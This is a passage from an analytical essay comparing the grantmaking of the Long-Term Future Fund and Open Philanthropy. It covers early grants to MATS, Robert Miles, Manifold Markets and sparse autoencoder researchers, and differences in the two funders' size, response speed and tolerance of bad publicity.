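The LTFF and Open Philanthropy therefore agreed about MATS. The LTFF may have enlarged the second cohort, but Open Philanthropy also funded the programme. MATS then influenced whom the LTFF funded, because most of its scholars applied to the LTFF. Open Philanthropy's money had thus helped to select and train many of the LTFF's applicants. Bergal thought that Open Philanthropy might fund some of the scholars itself.

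The LTFF did fund Robert Miles first, and Zhang and colleagues called it his first significant funder. The fund gave him another $121,575 in the year after the separation, including a $71,000 stipend. Its managers thought his videos, which typically got 100,000 to 200,000 views, had done a surprising amount of good for the price. They were less impressed by his other projects and by his output, since he had not released a new video in a year, but the manager who investigated the grant still rated it well above the bar for funding.

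They did not mention any later grant to Miles from Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for videos about AI risk. According to Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2023)*, it gave $1 million to another YouTube channel in May 2023, having first supported that channel in November 2021. That is about eight times what the LTFF gave Miles. The two funders need not have disagreed about his work. His project may have been too small for Open Philanthropy when he started, or he may never have needed to ask.

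The LTFF also funded Manifold Markets early, in February 2022, a couple of months after Manifold launched. In a comment on Zhang's Manifund listing, Austin Chen called the LTFF's $200,000 "a strong credible signal" that the effective altruism community cared about the project.

This was Zhang's first substantial investigation for the fund. He recommended the grant because he wanted to draw three very good engineers into longtermist work and keep a fast software team together, not because he believed play-money prediction markets would improve the world. In June 2023, he was still broadly glad that Manifold existed but had become less sure of the grant's value, partly because $200,000 had become much harder to spare.

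The FTX Future Fund also invested in Manifold, but neither Chen nor Zhang mentioned a grant or a rejection from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF's unusual bet on people with little track record may reflect a different taste from Open Philanthropy's. It may equally reflect an open application form and a manager with time to consider them.

The LTFF also supported Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham before their research became fashionable. They used sparse autoencoders, which break the activity inside a language model into parts people can interpret. Smith had been receiving $40,000 every six months for two years. Anthropic later published similar research, and Zhang believed the company had hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded to work on the technique.

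Zhang thought this research was some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field read a draft and strongly disagreed, arguing that only Anthropic's version gave other researchers enough reason to build on the idea. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted that he lacked the expertise to settle it. If he was right, the LTFF had backed good work early. But the grantees were individuals asking for modest stipends, and Open Philanthropy had very few people to read such requests at the time.

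### Size, speed and access

Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy could have handled the LTFF's applicants. He guessed that its longtermist community-building team made between 350 and 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. The LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. He expected that if most of the LTFF's grantees had gone to Open Philanthropy instead, they would have waited many months, or quickly been told that it had no time and that they should try funders like the LTFF. Since such a refusal would not be a judgment of the application, another funder could approve the same application without disagreeing with Open Philanthropy.

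The LTFF and Open Philanthropy employed the same person, but this did little to connect their applications. According to one LTFF manager, Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every project the LTFF liked but could not afford. In the sixteen months to April 2023, the LTFF referred only two grants, worth $501,000, to other funders. After the separation, the managers were looking for a way to share applications more systematically while leaving Open Philanthropy free to ignore them. This would help applicants, but Open Philanthropy would know that the LTFF already favoured the proposals it was reading.

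Speed explains less of the difference between the LTFF and Open Philanthropy than size does. In September 2023, the LTFF took about two months on average to respond to applications, with a median of about one month. Some applicants thought this was terrible for a fund meant to be an alternative to Open Philanthropy. Parikh answered that he had heard similar complaints about all the established funders, and that it was unclear whether Open Philanthropy was any faster. Zhang made a stronger case for the fund's speed in new fields, where he said other funders often took 6 to 24 months to get started.

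Zhang also tried to compare the quality of the two funders' decisions. For 2021 and 2022, he guessed that the LTFF's managers would think their own grants did more good per dollar, and that a typical Open Philanthropy grantmaker would think the opposite. Either differing opinions or ordinary pride in their own work could explain this. For the summer of 2023, he expected Open Philanthropy's staff to agree that the LTFF's weakest successful applications were better than Open Philanthropy's. This was not a sign of better judgment either, because a shortage of money had forced the LTFF to be choosier.

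The clearest difference Zhang claimed was that the LTFF tolerated bad publicity more than Open Philanthropy did. Two grantmakers can agree about how much good a project would do and still disagree about whether it is worth the embarrassment, which matters as much to the applicant as a disagreement about the research. Zhang's claim also fits with Good Ventures' decision to leave some fields for reasons other than their expected benefits. But the LTFF's managers disagreed with each other about grants that risked bad publicity, and Zhang had partly relied on Open Philanthropy to check for reputational harm.

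He saw a similar role for the LTFF in supporting researchers who might criticise AI companies. He argued that most other large funders in the field had real or apparent conflicts of interest, because their donors or staff had invested in those companies or were close to the people running them. A funder without such ties could reach a different decision from the same evidence. Zhang did not name any critic whom the LTFF had supported after another funder refused.

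Zhang's own examples of disagreement mostly ran in the other direction. In many of the cases of adverse selection he had collected, another funder approved a project that the LTFF rejected, often because of private information about the applicant. He did not say in the question session whether Open Philanthropy was ever the other funder.
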